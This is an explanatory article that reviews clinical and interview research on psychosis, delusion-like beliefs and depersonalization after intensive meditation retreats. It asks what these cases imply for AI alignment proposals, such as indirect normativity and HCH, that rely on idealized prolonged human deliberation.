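# Adverse effects of intensive meditation retreats as evidence about prolonged introspection

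## What is an intensive meditation retreat, and why compare it with prolonged thinking?

An intensive meditation retreat is a residential period of days, months or years in which people meditate for many hours a day, usually in silence. Monasteries in several Buddhist traditions have long held such retreats, and lay centres now offer them to the public. Many participants describe the experience as valuable. Some become distressed or confused, lose their ordinary sense of self, or develop beliefs that resemble delusions, and others go home wanting different things from life than before.

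These outcomes matter to clinicians and meditation teachers. They also bear on a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Some alignment proposals rely on the conclusions a human would reach after thinking for an extremely long time, but nobody has ever observed a human doing that. Retreats are one of the few settings where large numbers of ordinary people spend most of their waking hours attending to their own minds, with very little outside contact, and then return to friends and doctors who can see how they are. Whether retreats are good evidence about an idealized reasoner (a hypothetical human with copies of themselves, or with far more time or help than any real person has) depends a good deal on what retreatants do all day.

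### A day on a Goenka course

S. N. Goenka's ten-day Vipassana course is probably the best-known format for lay people. Goenka began teaching the technique in its modern form in 1969, according to the Goethe-Institut's *Embracing Stillness*. *Introduction to the Technique*, published by Dhamma Patapa, one of the tradition's centres, gives the full rules and timetable.

The wake-up bell rings at 4:00 am. Students meditate from 4:30 to 6:30, eat breakfast, and meditate again from 8:00 to 11:00. After lunch and a rest they sit from 1:00 to 5:00 pm, take a tea break, sit for another hour at 6:00, listen to a discourse for an hour and a quarter, and sit once more until 9:00. Lights go out at 9:30. This schedule includes ten and three-quarter hours of meditation a day and leaves at most six and a half hours for sleep. Someone who meditates for half an hour every morning at home would need about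 seven months to match the hours of ten such days.

The food is simple and vegetarian, and lunch is the last full meal. First-time students may have fruit and milky tea at 5:00 pm. Returning students agree not to eat after midday and drink only lemon water or tea without milk, so they go more than eighteen hours between meals.

"Noble Silence" prohibits speech, gestures and written notes from the start of the course until the morning of the last full day. Students hand in their phones, bring nothing to read or write with, and do no exercise more vigorous than walking. They also suspend prayer and all other meditation techniques, and agree to stay for the whole course. They may still speak to the management and to the teacher, who sees students privately for an hour at midday and takes questions in the hall for half an hour at night. Both sessions are for clarifying the technique and the evening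 talks, so a student whose thinking has started to become odd has few chances to learn this from someone else.

Students first watch their natural breath to concentrate, then observe the changing sensations of the body and the changing contents of the mind. The teaching also describes roughly what they will find. Dhamma Patapa lists the absence of a permanent self among the truths that a student comes to experience directly, so a weakened sense of self may be seen as progress on a retreat but as a symptom in a clinic. The centre warns applicants that old symptoms may resurface during or after a course, even in people whose mental health is currently stable, and it does not recommend the course to anyone with significant mental health problems.

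### Sesshins, three-year retreats and gentler formats

A Zen sesshin usually lasts up to a week. Participants sit for periods of roughly 30 to 50 minutes, with walking meditation in between, and the day also includes chanting, manual work and formal meals. In many lineages, each participant has short, frequent, private interviews with the teacher about their practice.

The traditional Tibetan long retreat lasts a little over three years. A small group lives in a closed enclosure and follows a set curriculum that includes prostrations, mantra recitation, deity visualization and yogic exercises, commonly in four long sessions a day. The retreat is about a hundred times as long as a Goenka course and gives retreatants much more to occupy them, since they have texts, rituals and each other.

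Some retreats are far milder than any of these. At Plum Village, a Buddhist community, silence runs only from the last evening activity until after breakfast, and the community's *Sample Schedule* sets aside one day a week with no formal practice. A survey that records only whether people have ever attended a retreat will therefore mix very different doses.

### What meditators do with their attention

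Concentration practice means holding attention on one object, such as the breath, and returning to it each time the mind wanders. In open monitoring, the meditator chooses no object and notices whatever comes up, such as a sound, an itch or a worry, without following it. Much of what Western programs teach as mindfulness draws on both. Baer, Crane and colleagues (2019) observe in *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* that scientific definitions of mindfulness usually combine attention to present experience with an attitude of openness, curiosity and acceptance toward it.

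In analytical meditation, which is prominent in Tibetan Buddhism, the meditator reasons through an argument, for instance by searching body and mind for anything that could be the self, and then rests attention on the conclusion. In koan practice, a Zen student contemplates a question or short story that ordinary reasoning does not settle, such as "What is the sound of one hand?" The student stays with it, sometimes for months, and brings answers to a teacher, who rejects most of them.

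Of these, analytical meditation looks most like the thinking a philosopher does. The Goenka course is very different. Dhamma Patapa tells applicants that Vipassana is "not an intellectual exercise", and a student who spent an afternoon of the course working out a problem in ethics would not be following the instructions. This makes it harder to learn about deliberation from retreats.

### Adverse effects, dissociation and psychosis

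An adverse effect is an unwanted effect that someone attributes to meditation, whether it lasts an hour or ten years. That is a low bar. Baer and colleagues take stricter definitions from research on psychotherapy, where harm means a sustained deterioration that the treatment directly causes, or an outcome worse than the person would have had without treatment. They also borrow a scale of severity:

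- mild: the event has no consequences
- moderate: it is distressing
- severe: it calls for countermeasures
- very severe: it has lasting negative consequences
- extremely severe: it threatens the person's life or puts them in hospital

Baer and colleagues do not think that mild and moderate events meet the definitions of harm. So a frightening night in the middle of a retreat is an adverse effect but may well not be a harm.

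Functional impairment is a reduced ability to work, study, relate to others or look after oneself. It deserves separate attention because how terrifying or pleasant an experience was doesn't determine whether the person can still do their job.

Dissociation is a disruption in the normal connection between experience, body, memory and self. Two forms recur in writing about meditation. Depersonalization is feeling detached from oneself, as if unreal or watching from outside, and derealization is feeling that the surrounding world is unreal or dreamlike. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically with hallucinations, badly disorganized thinking, or delusions (false beliefs held despite clear evidence). Delusion-like ideation is a belief that resembles a delusion, such as the belief that one has a special mission, whether or not anyone has diagnosed an illness. Case reports describe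 both dissociation and psychosis in meditators, often during intensive retreats.

Psychosis is more worrying than depersonalization for anyone who intends to act on the affected person's conclusions, because people with depersonalization usually know that the strangeness they experience is a feeling, while people in a psychosis often do not.

None of these terms covers a change in what a person cares about. Someone might leave a retreat calm, healthy and pleased, but no longer care about things that used to matter to them. A clinician would have nothing to record, but this could be the most important change for an AI system whose goal depended on what that person now wants.

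### Indirect normativity

Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a way of giving an AI a goal without writing the goal down. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying an AI's values by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the idea in a form close to mathematical in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He did not consider the result an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction.

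In rough outline, the construction starts with a mathematical model of a particular person, good enough to predict what that person would do in new circumstances. It puts the modelled person in a hypothetical environment where they are safe and have an enormously powerful computer. There they can think, run experiments and build any intellectual aids they like, for as long as they need. Their final output defines a score, and the AI acts to make that score high. The AI only has to reason about how the deliberation would turn out, without running it, as one might reason about what a friend would decide after sleeping on a problem. The goal's ethical content comes from what the person believes and cares about at the end, so it matters whether very long deliberation tends to derange people.

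The LessWrong post *Human minds are fragile* raised a related worry. A small dose of LSD or a little damage to the frontal lobes can transform a person's moral outlook, so a slightly inaccurate model of a brain might behave like a very different person. In a comment on the post, Christiano separated two parts of the 2012 proposal: modelling a person, and extrapolating by seeing what the person would do in a favourable environment. Christiano was not very worried about the modelling, because if small errors in a model produce wildly wrong behaviour, observations of the real person will quickly expose them. That seems a fair reply to worries about tampering and faulty copies, but retreats are relevant to the extrapolation. Nobody interferes with a retreatant's brain, and if the person changes anyway, a flawless model of that person might change in the same way when left alone to think.

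*Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, by Leake and Persson, uses mathematical notation to set out a later plan related to the approach in Christiano's post. In outline, a person answers a question during a limited interval, and the answer can start a new run of the same interval with new material, so a long deliberation would consist of many short ones.

### HCH

HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", is also Christiano's idea. In HCH, a person answering a question can put further questions to a machine, which answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. In effect, the person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. If the question is whether a city should build a dam, the person at the top might ask one copy about the fishery and another about the cost of electricity, and the second copy might give part of the arithmetic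 to a third. Christiano proposed HCH as the best available way to specify a human's "enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

The idea appears in actual plans for training AI. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the limit of a method called imitative amplification. A human answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate the human and model working together, and they repeat the cycle with the improved model. Given infinite data, model size and training time, the model would behave like HCH, which Hubinger calls "a massive tree of humans". The hope is that this system will be safe because it consists entirely of humans, whose conduct the designers can control. Hubinger adds that its safety is likely to depend heavily on which humans are in the tree and what policy they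 follow, and that they might adopt a bad policy by accident.

HCH need not contain any person who thinks for long, although people in the field sometimes speak of it as equivalent to one human thinking for a very long time. That may be a fair description of what designers hope to get out of HCH, but it is wrong as a description of anyone's experience. How long each copy works is a design choice. The research organisation Ought, which tested ways of dividing up thinking among real people, used very short stints. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes Relay, a web app in which participants take turns changing a shared workspace under a strict time limit, for example ten minutes each. Short limits are attractive mainly because it is much easier to collect many examples of ten-minute thinking than of thousand-day thinking. A designer with more resources could choose days or years. A copy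 that works for ten minutes thinks for far less time than a student on a Goenka course, whereas the person in Christiano's 2012 proposal could be on their own for longer than any monk.

### The inference from retreats to idealized reasoners

The argument that retreats should worry people who like these proposals has five links.

1. Some people change for the worse on retreats. They become delusional, dissociated or unable to function, or they come to hold values that they would earlier have rejected on good grounds.
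2. The retreat causes the change. People who would have fallen ill that month anyway, or who booked a place because they were already in trouble, do not count.
3. The active cause is sustained inward attention. A Goenka course also brings short nights, long gaps between meals, isolation and a teacher's account of what ought to happen, and any of these might do the damage instead.
4. Deliberation shares that cause. Thinking for a very long time about what is good would have to involve the same sort of attention as watching one's breath and body, or at least a sort with the same effects.
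5. Idealization does not remove it. The reasoner would have to remain exposed despite whatever rest, company, restarts or outside checks the designers provide.

The inference fails if any link fails. If lack of sleep turns out to explain the breakdowns, for example, then this evidence gives no reason to expect them in a simulated person who never gets tired. Moderate doubts also add up quickly. Someone who gives each of the five links an 80% chance of holding, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). With 90% for each link, the figure is 59%. These numbers are only illustrations, and the links are surely not all equally likely to hold.

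If a step in the comparison with retreats fails, very long deliberation could still be dangerous. The failure would remove one reason for thinking so, but the designers of these proposals would still have no direct observations of anyone who had tried it.

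## What happens when people become unstable on a retreat?

A modest number of well-described cases is enough to show that some people change for the worse on retreats, which is the first step in the argument. Researchers at Brown University have collected many such cases for the Varieties of Contemplative Experience project, and psychiatrists have published others, usually in reports on a single patient.

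### What 60 meditators reported

In *The varieties of contemplative experience*, Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017) interviewed Western Buddhists, mostly Americans, about effects they attributed to meditation. The interviewers asked what people had experienced, then asked directly about anything unexpected, challenging or difficult. They also asked how the interviewees and others had understood these experiences, and what had helped.

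The team completed 73 interviews and excluded 13. Four people had no difficulties to report, four had another problem that could explain their difficulties, and five had practice histories too mixed to classify. That left 60 practitioners, 20 each from the Theravāda, Zen and Tibetan traditions. Among them, 60% were meditation teachers, 43% had meditated for more than 10,000 hours, and all but two had finished college. The researchers also interviewed 32 experts (teachers and clinicians, 11 of whom were also in the practitioner group) about what they had seen in students and patients.

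The researchers used the practitioners' accounts to draw up a list of 59 kinds of experience in seven domains: thinking, perception, emotion, the body, motivation, the sense of self, and social life. The average practitioner reported about 20 of them. The most common was fear, anxiety, panic or paranoia, which 82% reported. But 75% reported positive emotions such as bliss, which sometimes gave way to depression or agitation. Changes in sleep affected 62% of practitioners, while 43% relived traumatic memories and 42% had hallucinations, visions or illusions. Changes in motivation and in the sense of self were also common.

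For 72% of the meditators, the trouble started during a retreat or immediately afterwards, and 41% were meditating for ten or more hours a day at the time, about as much as on a Goenka course. But a quarter were meditating for an hour a day or less. Seven people ran into difficulties within ten days of starting to meditate, while others had practised for decades first.

For 88% of the practitioners, the difficulties spilled over into life outside meditation. The difficulties lasted a median of one to three years, with a range from a few days to more than ten years. Lindahl and colleagues counted an impairment as moderate if the person temporarily lost a quarter to a half of their usual functioning or needed outpatient treatment, and as severe if they lost more than that, stayed impaired or needed inpatient treatment. By this standard, 73% had a moderate or severe impairment in at least one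 area of life. Suicidality affected 17%, and 17% were admitted to hospital, which is the highest grade on the scale that Baer and colleagues use. The median duration covers every kind of difficulty, including poor sleep and anxiety, so it does not show that most of these people were psychotic for a year or more.

None of these percentages is a rate of harm among meditators, because the researchers deliberately looked for unusual cases. Experienced teachers passed the study's contact details to students who had had notable or challenging experiences, and many of those students told fellow meditators about it. Interviews with people recruited this way can show how difficulties develop and how long they last, but not how likely a meditator is to have them. The 17% who went into hospital are about ten people, and nobody knows whether they came from a population of ten thousand meditators or ten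 million. The 72% figure also doesn't show how much riskier retreats are than daily practice, because that comparison requires knowing how much of their meditation people do on retreat.

The sample probably also misses some of the worst outcomes, because it excludes people whose earlier illness could account for all of their symptoms, and retreatants who died could not be interviewed. It does show that some experienced, well-educated people, many of whom had a teacher and a community at the time, have had serious and lasting problems that they attribute to meditation.

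### Delusion-like ideation

In the 2017 study, 47% of practitioners reported beliefs that the researchers grouped as delusional, irrational or paranormal, a category they found harder to define than any other. *I was trying to save the world* (Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) re-examined this category after a follow-up study had added eight practitioners and one expert from the Goenka tradition. Of the 68 practitioners, 33 described at least one delusion-like idea related to meditation.

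The definition includes beliefs that the practitioner later called delusional, beliefs that alarmed a teacher or relative, and beliefs that most Westerners would find odd but many traditional Buddhists would not, such as an insight into a past life. So 33 is not a count of psychoses. The researchers sorted these beliefs into eight types.

| Type | Practitioners (of 33) | An example from the interviews |
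|---|---|---|
| Special knowledge | 13 | Feeling what was happening to people in other places |
| Death or dying | 9 | An unshakeable feeling of being dead, in someone who knew it was false |
| Paranoia: danger from others | 8 | Fear that people were trying to steal one's brain |
| Grandiosity | 7 | Certainty about a plan for one's job that made no sense after the retreat |
| Paranoia: general | 7 | Hearing every sound in the meditation hall as the start of something terrible |
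| Being controlled | 5 | An energy with its own will that wanted the body to move in certain ways |
| Ideas of reference | 5 | Taking a number as a message announcing one's enlightenment |
| Misidentification | 2 | Throwing water in a teacher's face in the belief that she was part of a plot |

Seven people also had ideas that fitted none of these types. About half of the 33 reported more than one type, and one person reported six.

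The practitioner with the plan for work was sure that it was a wonderful insight, and realized it wasn't as soon as the retreat ended. This mistake seems minor beside the belief in a plot, but it matters to anyone who means to act on conclusions reached in seclusion, because the practitioner didn't notice it while still on the retreat.

In 27 of the 33 people, the ideas persisted outside formal practice, while in the other six they stayed within the immediate context of meditation. Twenty-two people suffered distress or disruption to their behaviour and functioning, and eight left the retreat or had to leave. Four or five were hospitalised, and nine or eleven were prescribed antipsychotic drugs (the paper's counts vary slightly). These numbers all depend on what people happened to mention, so they may be too low. Sixteen of the 33 said they went on meditating.

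Only seven people ended up with a purely psychiatric view of what happened to them. Another 15 had received psychiatric care or a diagnosis but still thought the experience was partly or wholly religious, and 11 either never considered a psychiatric explanation or rejected it.

One man increased his Vipassana practice at 35, and about six months later he began to feel an energy moving through his body, which he came to treat as a guide. Once, after a basketball game, he felt it lift him out of the bath and walk him to a second-floor balcony. He had already raised one leg to climb onto the edge when it struck him that the energy wanted to fly and that he could not. He pulled back, trembling, and has since been more careful about when to surrender to it. He is now a spiritual teacher and says the whole experience has brought him peace. He might score low on a questionnaire about functional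 impairment, although he still believes that an outside will acts through his body.

Buddhist writers described such states long before psychiatrists did. Solomonova and colleagues point out that the *Śūraṅgama Sūtra*, a text influential in East Asian Buddhism, lists 50 states that can mislead a concentrated mind, including the conviction that one has become a saint. Düdjom Lingpa, a nineteenth-century Tibetan Buddhist, wrote of meditators who take birdsong as a personal omen. Ten of the 33 experts in the modern study had seen delusion-like ideas in their students or clients. They usually treated these as a reason to watch the person closely or step in, though three experts regarded some such ideas as a normal part of practice.

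### A retreat on emptiness

Two of the cases Solomonova and colleagues describe show how such beliefs grow. The first is a woman from Eastern Europe who had no history of mental illness, though she had been sexually abused as a child. She first tried meditation at 32, on a ten-day retreat with a Tibetan Buddhist teacher. Its theme was emptiness, the Buddhist teaching that things, including the self, do not exist independently in the way they seem to.

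After about five days, one woman on a retreat went into what she called "a kind of trance", and then had no thoughts for about three days. She felt herself dissolving and feared she might die or leave her body. She also began to think that she was special and that the teacher had something special to tell her.

At this point she still suspected something was wrong and asked the teacher whether she was going crazy. He told her to keep meditating on emptiness, with the intention of benefiting all people. An assistant teacher said that progress should make her happy rather than afraid. Her boyfriend, who was on the same retreat, suggested she stop, but she carried on.

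On the way home the ideas got worse. Traffic signs seemed to carry messages for her, and she came to believe that her friends were bad people who wanted to hurt her. Three days later she was in hospital, where doctors gave her two injections of diazepam, a sedative. She slept for 16 hours and began to feel better.

Three weeks later she started meditating again. She felt a "special need inside" to restart the experience and did not expect another psychosis. After about three days the anxiety and paranoia returned, now with thoughts of hell and evil, and she believed the people around her were demons. A doctor came to her home and gave her injections of haloperidol, an antipsychotic, which stabilized her. Her diagnosis was polymorphic psychotic disorder, a short psychosis with varied, changing symptoms. She and her psychologist thought the retreat had caused it.

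Medication and sleep seem to have ended the first episode, and medication seems to have ended the second, and nobody argued her out of either one. She had asked the right question early, while she could still doubt herself, but the person with the most authority to answer it treated her state as part of the practice.

### The retreat as a "set-up"

The second case is an American man from a warm and affluent family, with no history of mental illness or trauma. He had taken three ten-day Goenka courses and had only good experiences. On his fourth, at age 23, he pushed himself much harder.

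By about day eight he was having visions in which he had to sacrifice himself to save humanity. At first he thought this was "kind of crazy", but soon he could no longer see the visions as mental images. He took Goenka's mention of a tree in a recorded evening talk as an instruction to sit under a particular tree and suffer as the Buddha had.

He then concluded that the whole retreat was a "set-up", and that a student became free by leaving. So one evening he strode into the hall, picked out a teacher and announced "I am!", believing this was a code that would show the teachers he had understood. One of them suggested that he go to hospital, and an assistant drove him there but left him to decide whether to go in. He thought this was also part of the set-up and chose not to.

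He went back to the retreat, and the staff let him drive other students home afterwards. His behaviour unnerved the students so much that they asked to get out of the car. At home he sat under a tree in the lotus position, where his terrified parents found him and insisted that he get help. He saw therapists for a few months, without receiving a diagnosis or taking medication. He also talked to meditation teachers, because he thought the experience had been partly spiritual and partly delusional, but nobody could tell him which parts were which. His ideas of reference faded over six months.

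It is hard to say what ended this episode beyond time and ordinary life. It seems to have lasted so long because, once he believed in the set-up, he could fit almost any evidence into it, including the offer of a hospital bed. If someone had asked him that night whether he was thinking clearly, he would probably have confidently said yes. This is a problem for any plan that relies on people in seclusion to report when their own thinking has gone wrong. The staff did notice that something was wrong, but they left the decision to him when he was in no state to judge it.

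### Reports from psychiatrists

Psychiatrists' case reports usually focus more on diagnosis and treatment than on what the experience meant to the patient. *Psychosis Triggered by Intensive Meditation* (Galvao de Oliveira, 2025) describes a 31-year-old woman who was treated by a London mental health service after leaving a seven-day retreat early. The retreat involved long sitting meditations and very little social contact. After three days, she began to hear voices and see people's faces turn demonic. She believed that she and her family were in grave danger and that only her death could save them. Her symptoms cleared within six days on a low dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine.

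She had also had a drug-induced psychosis six years earlier. Galvao de Oliveira calls her previously healthy and regards stress from the meditation as the main trigger, because she had no symptoms between the two episodes and her urine test for drugs was negative. That explanation may well be right, but the earlier episode had already shown that she could become psychotic, so her case is weak evidence about people who have never had a psychosis.

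Psychiatrists were describing patients like her decades ago. Walsh and Roche had observed several thousand people in intensive meditation training, and in *Precipitation of acute psychotic episodes by intensive meditation* (1979) they described the three psychotic episodes they knew of. All three patients had a history of schizophrenia and several earlier hospital stays. One, a man of 25, had stopped taking his antipsychotic medication. On the third day of a silent week-long retreat he began fasting and sleeping at most two hours a night, and on the seventh he wept, screamed and needed physical restraint. Four hours after a dose of medication he was calm and rational. A woman of 23, on a two-week retreat with 18 hours of meditation a day, accused people of stealing her possessions. She could describe her breakdown with remarkable clarity, which Walsh and Roche attributed to her training.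 The third patient, also a woman of 23, made a serious suicide attempt within hours of an interview about her odd behaviour.

In later cases, such episodes also happened to people with no psychiatric history, although Walsh and Roche had thought that only people with a history of schizophrenia seemed to be at risk. Neither the woman on the emptiness retreat nor the man who believed in the set-up had such a history. In *Meditation as a Therapy or a Threat*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2024) report seven patients from India who fell ill after meditating, six of whom had no earlier psychiatric illness. One was a widow of 38 who had joined an ashram a month before. After seven days of deep meditation there, she believed that her organs had stopped working and that she was already dead, and she refused food because she thought the dead did not need it. She recovered on medication and had no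 relapse during a year of follow-up, even after she stopped taking it.

Sharma, Mahapatra and Gupta (2019), in *Meditation-induced psychosis*, searched the literature in English and found only 28 cases of psychosis linked to meditation, in 19 studies. Fourteen of the patients had another possible trigger, such as insomnia, too little food, stress, drugs or a history of mental illness. The small total is weak evidence that psychosis on retreats is rare, because most psychiatrists who treat such a patient never write a paper about it.

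### When symptoms return with practice

A single case report is weak evidence that a retreat caused someone's psychosis, because some people become psychotic every year without meditating. Walsh and Roche estimated that tens of thousands of Americans were attending intensive retreats annually in the 1970s, so a few would have fallen ill on retreat by coincidence. People on retreat would also have been close to the typical age for a brief psychotic episode. *Clinical outcomes in brief psychotic episodes* (Provenzani, Salazar de Pablo and colleagues, 2021), a review of studies covering more than 15,000 people who had such episodes, found an average age of 31.

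Drug-safety researchers have the same problem when a patient develops a rash after taking a new pill. They check whether the rash clears up when the patient stops the pill (a positive dechallenge) and whether it returns when the patient restarts it (a positive rechallenge). Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023), in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, count a positive rechallenge among the strongest types of evidence for a causal link, because two coincidences are less likely than one. Recovery after stopping is weaker evidence because some conditions come and go by themselves, and if doctors also treated the patient, nobody can tell whether stopping helped.

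*Meditation-Induced Psychosis* (Joshi, Manandhar and Sharma, 2021) describes a 33-year-old man in Nepal who had become psychotic nine years earlier, after ten days of intensive Vipassana. He had recovered within a month on medication and then stayed well without it. Assuming that the danger had passed, he signed up for a 20-day course. On the 16th day he began saying that people were watching him and wanted to harm him, and two days later he was sent home. At home he accused his wife of having an affair with his brother, burned her clothes and attacked her because he thought she had poisoned his food. He left hospital on the tenth day of his stay, free of psychotic symptoms, with advice never to meditate again.

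A rough calculation shows why this is stronger evidence than a single episode. He and Wang (2026), in *Diagnostic stability and long-term outcomes of acute and transient psychotic disorders*, combined five studies and found that 43% of people relapsed after a brief psychosis, though the studies varied a lot. Suppose that this man had a 43% chance of relapsing within nine years, and that the relapse was equally likely to start on any day. The chance of it starting during one particular 20-day course would be 0.43 × 20/3,285, or about 1 in 380. The true figure is probably lower, because relapses tend to come early. In the studies that Provenzani and colleagues reviewed, 20% of people with this type of psychosis had relapsed by one year and 28% by two, but only 31% at three years or more.

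However, the man's doctors published his case because of the coincidence. If several hundred people with a similar history go back to retreats, chance alone should produce about one case like his, and nobody knows how many do go back. A psychiatrist has little reason to write up a patient who returns to a retreat and is fine. Solomonova and colleagues do describe one such person, a man with bipolar disorder whose Zen practice in his youth had been accompanied by mania and delusions. After long breaks over 25 years, he took up a gentler practice with no reported ill effects. Joshi and colleagues used a standard questionnaire for drug reactions and rated the link between meditation and psychosis in their patient as only "possible". Girard (1987), in *Conclusiveness of rechallenge in the interpretation of adverse drug reactions*, similarly complained that people often accept rechallenge too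 readily as proof.

The relapse of the woman on the emptiness retreat is weaker evidence than it seems. Her two episodes were only three weeks apart, and her first treatment was a sedative and a long sleep, so the original psychosis may never have ended. Provenzani and colleagues counted a recurrence only if it came at least three months after the first episode, so they would not have counted hers. The "special need" that drew her back to meditation could also have been an early symptom of the relapse rather than a cause of it.

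Yorston (2001) reported that one patient had two separate manic episodes, one after yoga meditation and one after Zen, which makes it a little harder to blame a single teacher or technique. In the larger Varieties study, 61% of practitioners said that their difficulties returned when they resumed meditating, and 60% said that their difficulties eased when they cut down. But these figures rely on memory and cover every kind of difficulty, from strange lights to paranoia, and the researchers had recruited people because they blamed meditation for something.

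A second retreat also brings back the short nights, the missed meals and the isolation. The man in Nepal was sleeping four to five hours a night and eating once a day, so his relapse is evidence against the retreat as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of meditation. A case reported by Singh and colleagues comes closer to isolating it. Their patient, a 21-year-old man, had started following meditation videos on YouTube at weekends, and this was the only change in his life. For a month, every weekend's practice brought on an episode in which he felt detached from his body and the people around him seemed to be acting on a stage. His recovery is weak evidence that meditation was the cause, because he stopped meditating and started medication at the same time, but the episodes had already returned several times before that. Expectation could also have played a part. A drug researcher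 can give a patient a dummy pill the second time, but this man knew each weekend that he was about to meditate, and after the first episode or two he had good reason to be nervous.

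## What do retreats do to the sense of being a self?

When meditators say they lost their sense of self, they may mean any of several changes, including feeling detached from their body, as that young man did. Most people feel that they end at their skin, that their thoughts are their own, and that they themselves decide to stand up. They rarely notice these feelings, and they can lose one without losing the others.

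Lindahl and colleagues sorted their 60 meditators' reports about the self into six kinds of change. One is a change in the narrative self, which is a person's story of who they are and what they value. The other five are more basic. *I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here* (Lindahl and Britton, 2019) quotes many of the meditators' descriptions.

### Five basic changes

The boundary between oneself and everything else changed for 53% of the meditators. A Zen practitioner raking leaves on a retreat felt that "this is all me", meaning the rake, the ground, the trees and the sky. He counted this as kenshō, the Zen term for a glimpse of awakening. Another man lost his sense of personal space and found it painful when anyone came near, as if they were inside him.

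A quarter lost the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts. One woman stopped on a staircase and thought, "Why am I climbing up the stairs? Who did that?"

Another change, also reported by 25%, was losing the basic sense of existing. One man kept telling his teachers that he had a "feeling of not really being here" and asked them what he looked like. They told him to focus on the sensation, but he could not find one because not being there does not feel like anything in particular.

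Twenty-two percent had a change in embodiment, the feeling of being located in one's body. A mother of two young children felt that she was eight to ten inches to the right of her body and could not get back in, which she described as a year in a hell realm.

Eighteen percent lost the sense of ownership, the feeling that thoughts, emotions and body parts belong to oneself. One man could feel a hand, but said "it didn't feel like my hand".

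The interviewers did not ask directly about the sense of self, so these figures count only people who brought it up. Like the study's other percentages, they are not rates for meditators in general.

Some people whose sense of self changed on retreat had wanted it to. Lindahl and Britton cite an early Buddhist discourse that tells practitioners to regard everything in body and mind with the thought "This is not mine, this I am not, this is not my self." Secular courses teach a mild version of this, in which participants learn to replace "I am angry" with "anger is present". But the change could harm even people who wanted it. One woman went on a retreat where "all we did was talk about 'no-self'", and on the two-block walk home she froze in terror, feeling that she had no connection to the ground. She had agoraphobia for the next nine years.

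### Which changes went with impairment?

The 2019 analysis added the eight Goenka practitioners from the follow-up study. Of the 68 people, 49 reported some change in the sense of self. Of those 49, 55% found the change distressing and 45% had some functional impairment from it. The rates of distress and impairment varied widely between types of change.

| Change | People | Distress | Impairment | Neither |
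|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 34 | 35% | 24% | 65% |
| Embodiment | 16 | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| Agency | 15 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Basic sense of existing | 14 | 64% | 50% | 36% |
| Ownership | 10 | 40% | 30% | 60% |

Losing the sense of a boundary between self and world was the most common change and the least harmful. Losing the sense of existing, or basic self, was the most distressing, and 13 of the 14 cases began on a retreat. It impaired half of those who reported it, about the same proportion as for changes in the narrative self (8 of 15). These groups are small, and one person more or less would change the percentages for basic self by seven points.

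Lindahl and Britton also found that people with more kinds of change were more likely to have an impairment. The correlation was 0.35, so the number of changes accounts for only about 12% of the variation in impairment (0.35²). With 49 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.6. Impaired people may also have thought harder about what had happened to them and so had more to describe.

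Tradition, gender, psychiatric history and past trauma did not predict impairment, nor did whether the change began on a retreat. A sample of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, so these factors may still matter.

### Is this depersonalization?

Psychiatrists would recognize many of these descriptions. *Self-induced depersonalization syndrome* (Kennedy, 1976) reports two people who became depersonalized in ordinary waking life after using meditative techniques. Kennedy suggested that it might be appropriate to refer some such patients to responsible meditation groups, where they would learn to see the state as desirable.

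In *Depersonalization and Meditation*, Castillo (1990) reviewed the literature, interviewed six meditators, and concluded that meditation can cause depersonalization and derealization, and that the state can become apparently permanent. But it need not bring much anxiety or any impairment at work or in relationships. Whether a person is anxious depends largely on what they think the experience means. Six interviews are enough to show that someone can live calmly in this state, but not to estimate how many people do.

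*A cross-sectional survey on depersonalization/derealization and meditation-induced alterations of the self* (Pons, Galante and colleagues, 2026) was the first quantitative comparison. It included 60 people whose experiences of this kind came from meditation and 61 whose experiences had other triggers, mostly stress, anxiety, trauma or depression. Everyone filled in the Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale, on which the usual clinical cutoff is 70. The meditation group averaged 93 and the other group 109, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores were above the cutoff for 62% of the meditation group and 77% of the other group.

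The groups differed much more in emotional tone. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the meditators averaged 4.4 and the other group 3.0. Most meditators had mixed feelings. People could tick more than one answer, and 92% of meditators ticked something positive and 77% something negative. Eight meditators also filled in the survey about an episode with another trigger. Their depersonalization scores were similar for both, but they found the meditation episodes more mystical and less difficult. This comparison is useful because the same people reported both kinds of episode, although eight is a very small sample.

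These results fit Castillo's view fairly well, with two reservations. Among people who scored 70 or more, the meditators' experiences were no longer significantly less difficult than the others', so a favourable interpretation may not protect people much when the state is strong. The groups also differed in many ways besides the trigger. The meditators were older and mostly male, and only 12% had a current mental disorder, compared with 43% of the others. Pons and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences, but people who join meditation forums probably also differ in what they believe about the self.

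These changes can happen without a retreat. About 60% of the meditators who answered the question had never been on a retreat before their first episode. Of 44 people who gave details, 25 said that at least one of the changes was permanent. The permanent change they chose most often was feeling so detached from their thoughts that the thoughts seemed to have a life of their own.

Derealization seems to be less common among meditators in general than in this survey. Most of its participants had both depersonalization and derealization, but Pons and colleagues had advertised for people with one or the other. In the 2017 interviews, only 7% reported derealization.

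### When people welcome the change

All of the evidence so far comes from people selected for unusual or difficult experiences. In *The occurrence of psychologically profound, meaningful, and mystical experiences*, Zanesco and colleagues (2023) instead studied experienced meditators on a month-long insight retreat and similarly experienced meditators in daily life. Both groups completed questionnaires before and after the same three weeks.

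The retreatants reported more profound insights, more powerful emotions and more unusual perceptions than the control group. They also scored higher on several parts of a standard scale of mystical experience, including inner unity, transcendence, sacredness and deeply felt positive emotion. So losing the ordinary limits of the self can be among the best experiences of a retreat.

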